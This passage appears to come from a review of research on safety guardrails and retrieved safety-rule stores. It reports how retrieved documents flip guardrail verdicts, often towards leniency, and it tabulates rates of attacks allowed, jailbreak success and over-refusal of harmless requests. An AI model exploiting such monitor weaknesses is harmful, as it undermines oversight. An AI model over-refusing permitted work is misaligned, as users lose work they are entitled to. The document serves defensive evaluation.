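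The relevance of the passages had a smaller and less consistent effect. Random passages caused fewer flips than relevant ones for four of the five guardrails when they judged answers, but for only three when they judged harmful requests. Replacing BM25 with an embedding search lowered most flip rates but did not eliminate flips. Flip rates also depended on which model wrote the answer, with Gemma-7B's answers causing the fewest flips for two versions of Llama Guard and the most for GPT-oss-20B.

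Neither fix that She and colleagues tried worked well. Setting GPT-oss-120B to high reasoning effort lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on answers. GPT-oss-20B often ran out of space while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips for all five on answers but for only three on requests. It also raised the proportion of harmful flips for four of them on requests.

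### From Wikipedia passages to safety rules

These results apply to an assistant that retrieves ordinary documents and passes them to a guardrail together with the user's request. Where possible, the guardrail should see the request on its own. If the request makes sense only with the documents, the system could judge it with and without them and look more closely whenever the verdicts differ.

These results apply less directly to retrieved safety rules. A guardrail should ignore a Wikipedia passage, but a relevant rule is supposed to affect its verdict, so a changed verdict may be what the operator wants. Prohibitions may also push verdicts towards refusal instead of towards "safe". A closer parallel to the Wikipedia passage is a rule retrieved by mistake, which becomes more likely as the store grows.

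Liu and colleagues tested five judges with and without SafeHarbor's rules, although they didn't try irrelevant ones:

| Judge | Harmless requests refused (%) | Attacks allowed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 → 12.0 | 1.4 → 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.7 → 13.0 | 1.0 → 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.8 → 17.7 | 3.8 → 9.1 |
| Mistral-8B | 55.8 → 17.3 | 3.4 → 10.1 |
| LlamaGuard | 13.5 → 8.6 | 12.0 → 15.9 |

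Every judge became more accurate overall but also allowed more attacks. SafeHarbor's exemptions are the obvious explanation, but part of the shift could be the general leniency that the Wikipedia passages also produced. To separate the two effects, an operator could give the judge irrelevant rules of the same length and count how many attacks it no longer refuses.

### Do stronger models benefit less?

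A model that already refuses most harmful requests leaves less for a store to improve. SafeHarbor's results for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5, mentioned earlier, come from a test that also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Benign requests refused (%) | Score on benign tasks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.8 → 94.3 | 1.1 → 17.6 | 82.1 → 65.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.3 → 84.9 | 2.8 → 5.6 | 69.4 → 68.1 |
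| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1 → 84.1 | 18.7 → 14.8 | 59.7 → 62.1 |

SafeHarbor cut the number of harmful requests that models failed to refuse by 90% for Qwen3-32B, 51% for GPT-5 and 20% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With SafeHarbor, Qwen3-32B refused more attacks than the other two models, but its performance on benign tasks also dropped far more. Claude became slightly safer and more useful, probably because the exemptions corrected some of its unnecessary refusals. A model's starting balance between caution and helpfulness may therefore matter as much as its general ability.

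MENTOR's results for 14 models allow a broader comparison. The table shows six of them, with JSR averaged over the three domains and the proportion of unsafe answers that the rules removed in a single pass:

| Model | No guidance (%) | Rules in prompt (%) | Unsafe answers removed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1 | 26.8 | 59 |
| Grok-4 | 63.1 | 7.3 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.0 | 1.7 | 96 |
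| Kimi-K2 | 33.1 | 1.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 30.8 | 9.8 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.8 | 2.9 | 86 |

Safer models usually had less to gain in percentage points, but the rules often removed a larger share of their unsafe answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both had plenty of room to improve, but the rules removed only 59% of each model's unsafe answers, a relatively small share. GPT-5 was the exception among the stronger models. It was safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2 without the rules, but gave several times as many unsafe answers as they did with them.

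In secure coding, the benefit of guidance also does not steadily decline as models get stronger. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest unaided score of the six models that Shi and Zhang tested on CodeGuard+, and RESCUE still raised it from 64.6 to 69.7. Llama3.1-8B started at 53.7 and gained half as much. However, guidance can worsen a model's performance on tasks it already does well. On tasks involving memory errors, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 91.9 to 86.3 with RESCUE, though with 27 such tasks this is a difference of only one or two.

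The judge's ability matters too. On Agent-SafetyBench, using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge instead of the small agent itself raised refusals of unsafe tool tasks by 5.6 points for Mistral-8B and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. That benchmark doesn't show whether the larger judge also refused more legitimate work. But in the test of five judges above, Qwen2.5-72B with SafeHarbor's rules made fewer mistakes of both kinds than either small general model.

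GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model these three studies tried to make safer with a store. A newer model may need fewer reminders, but it can still misapply the rules it receives, as GPT-5.5 often did in *SafePyramid*.
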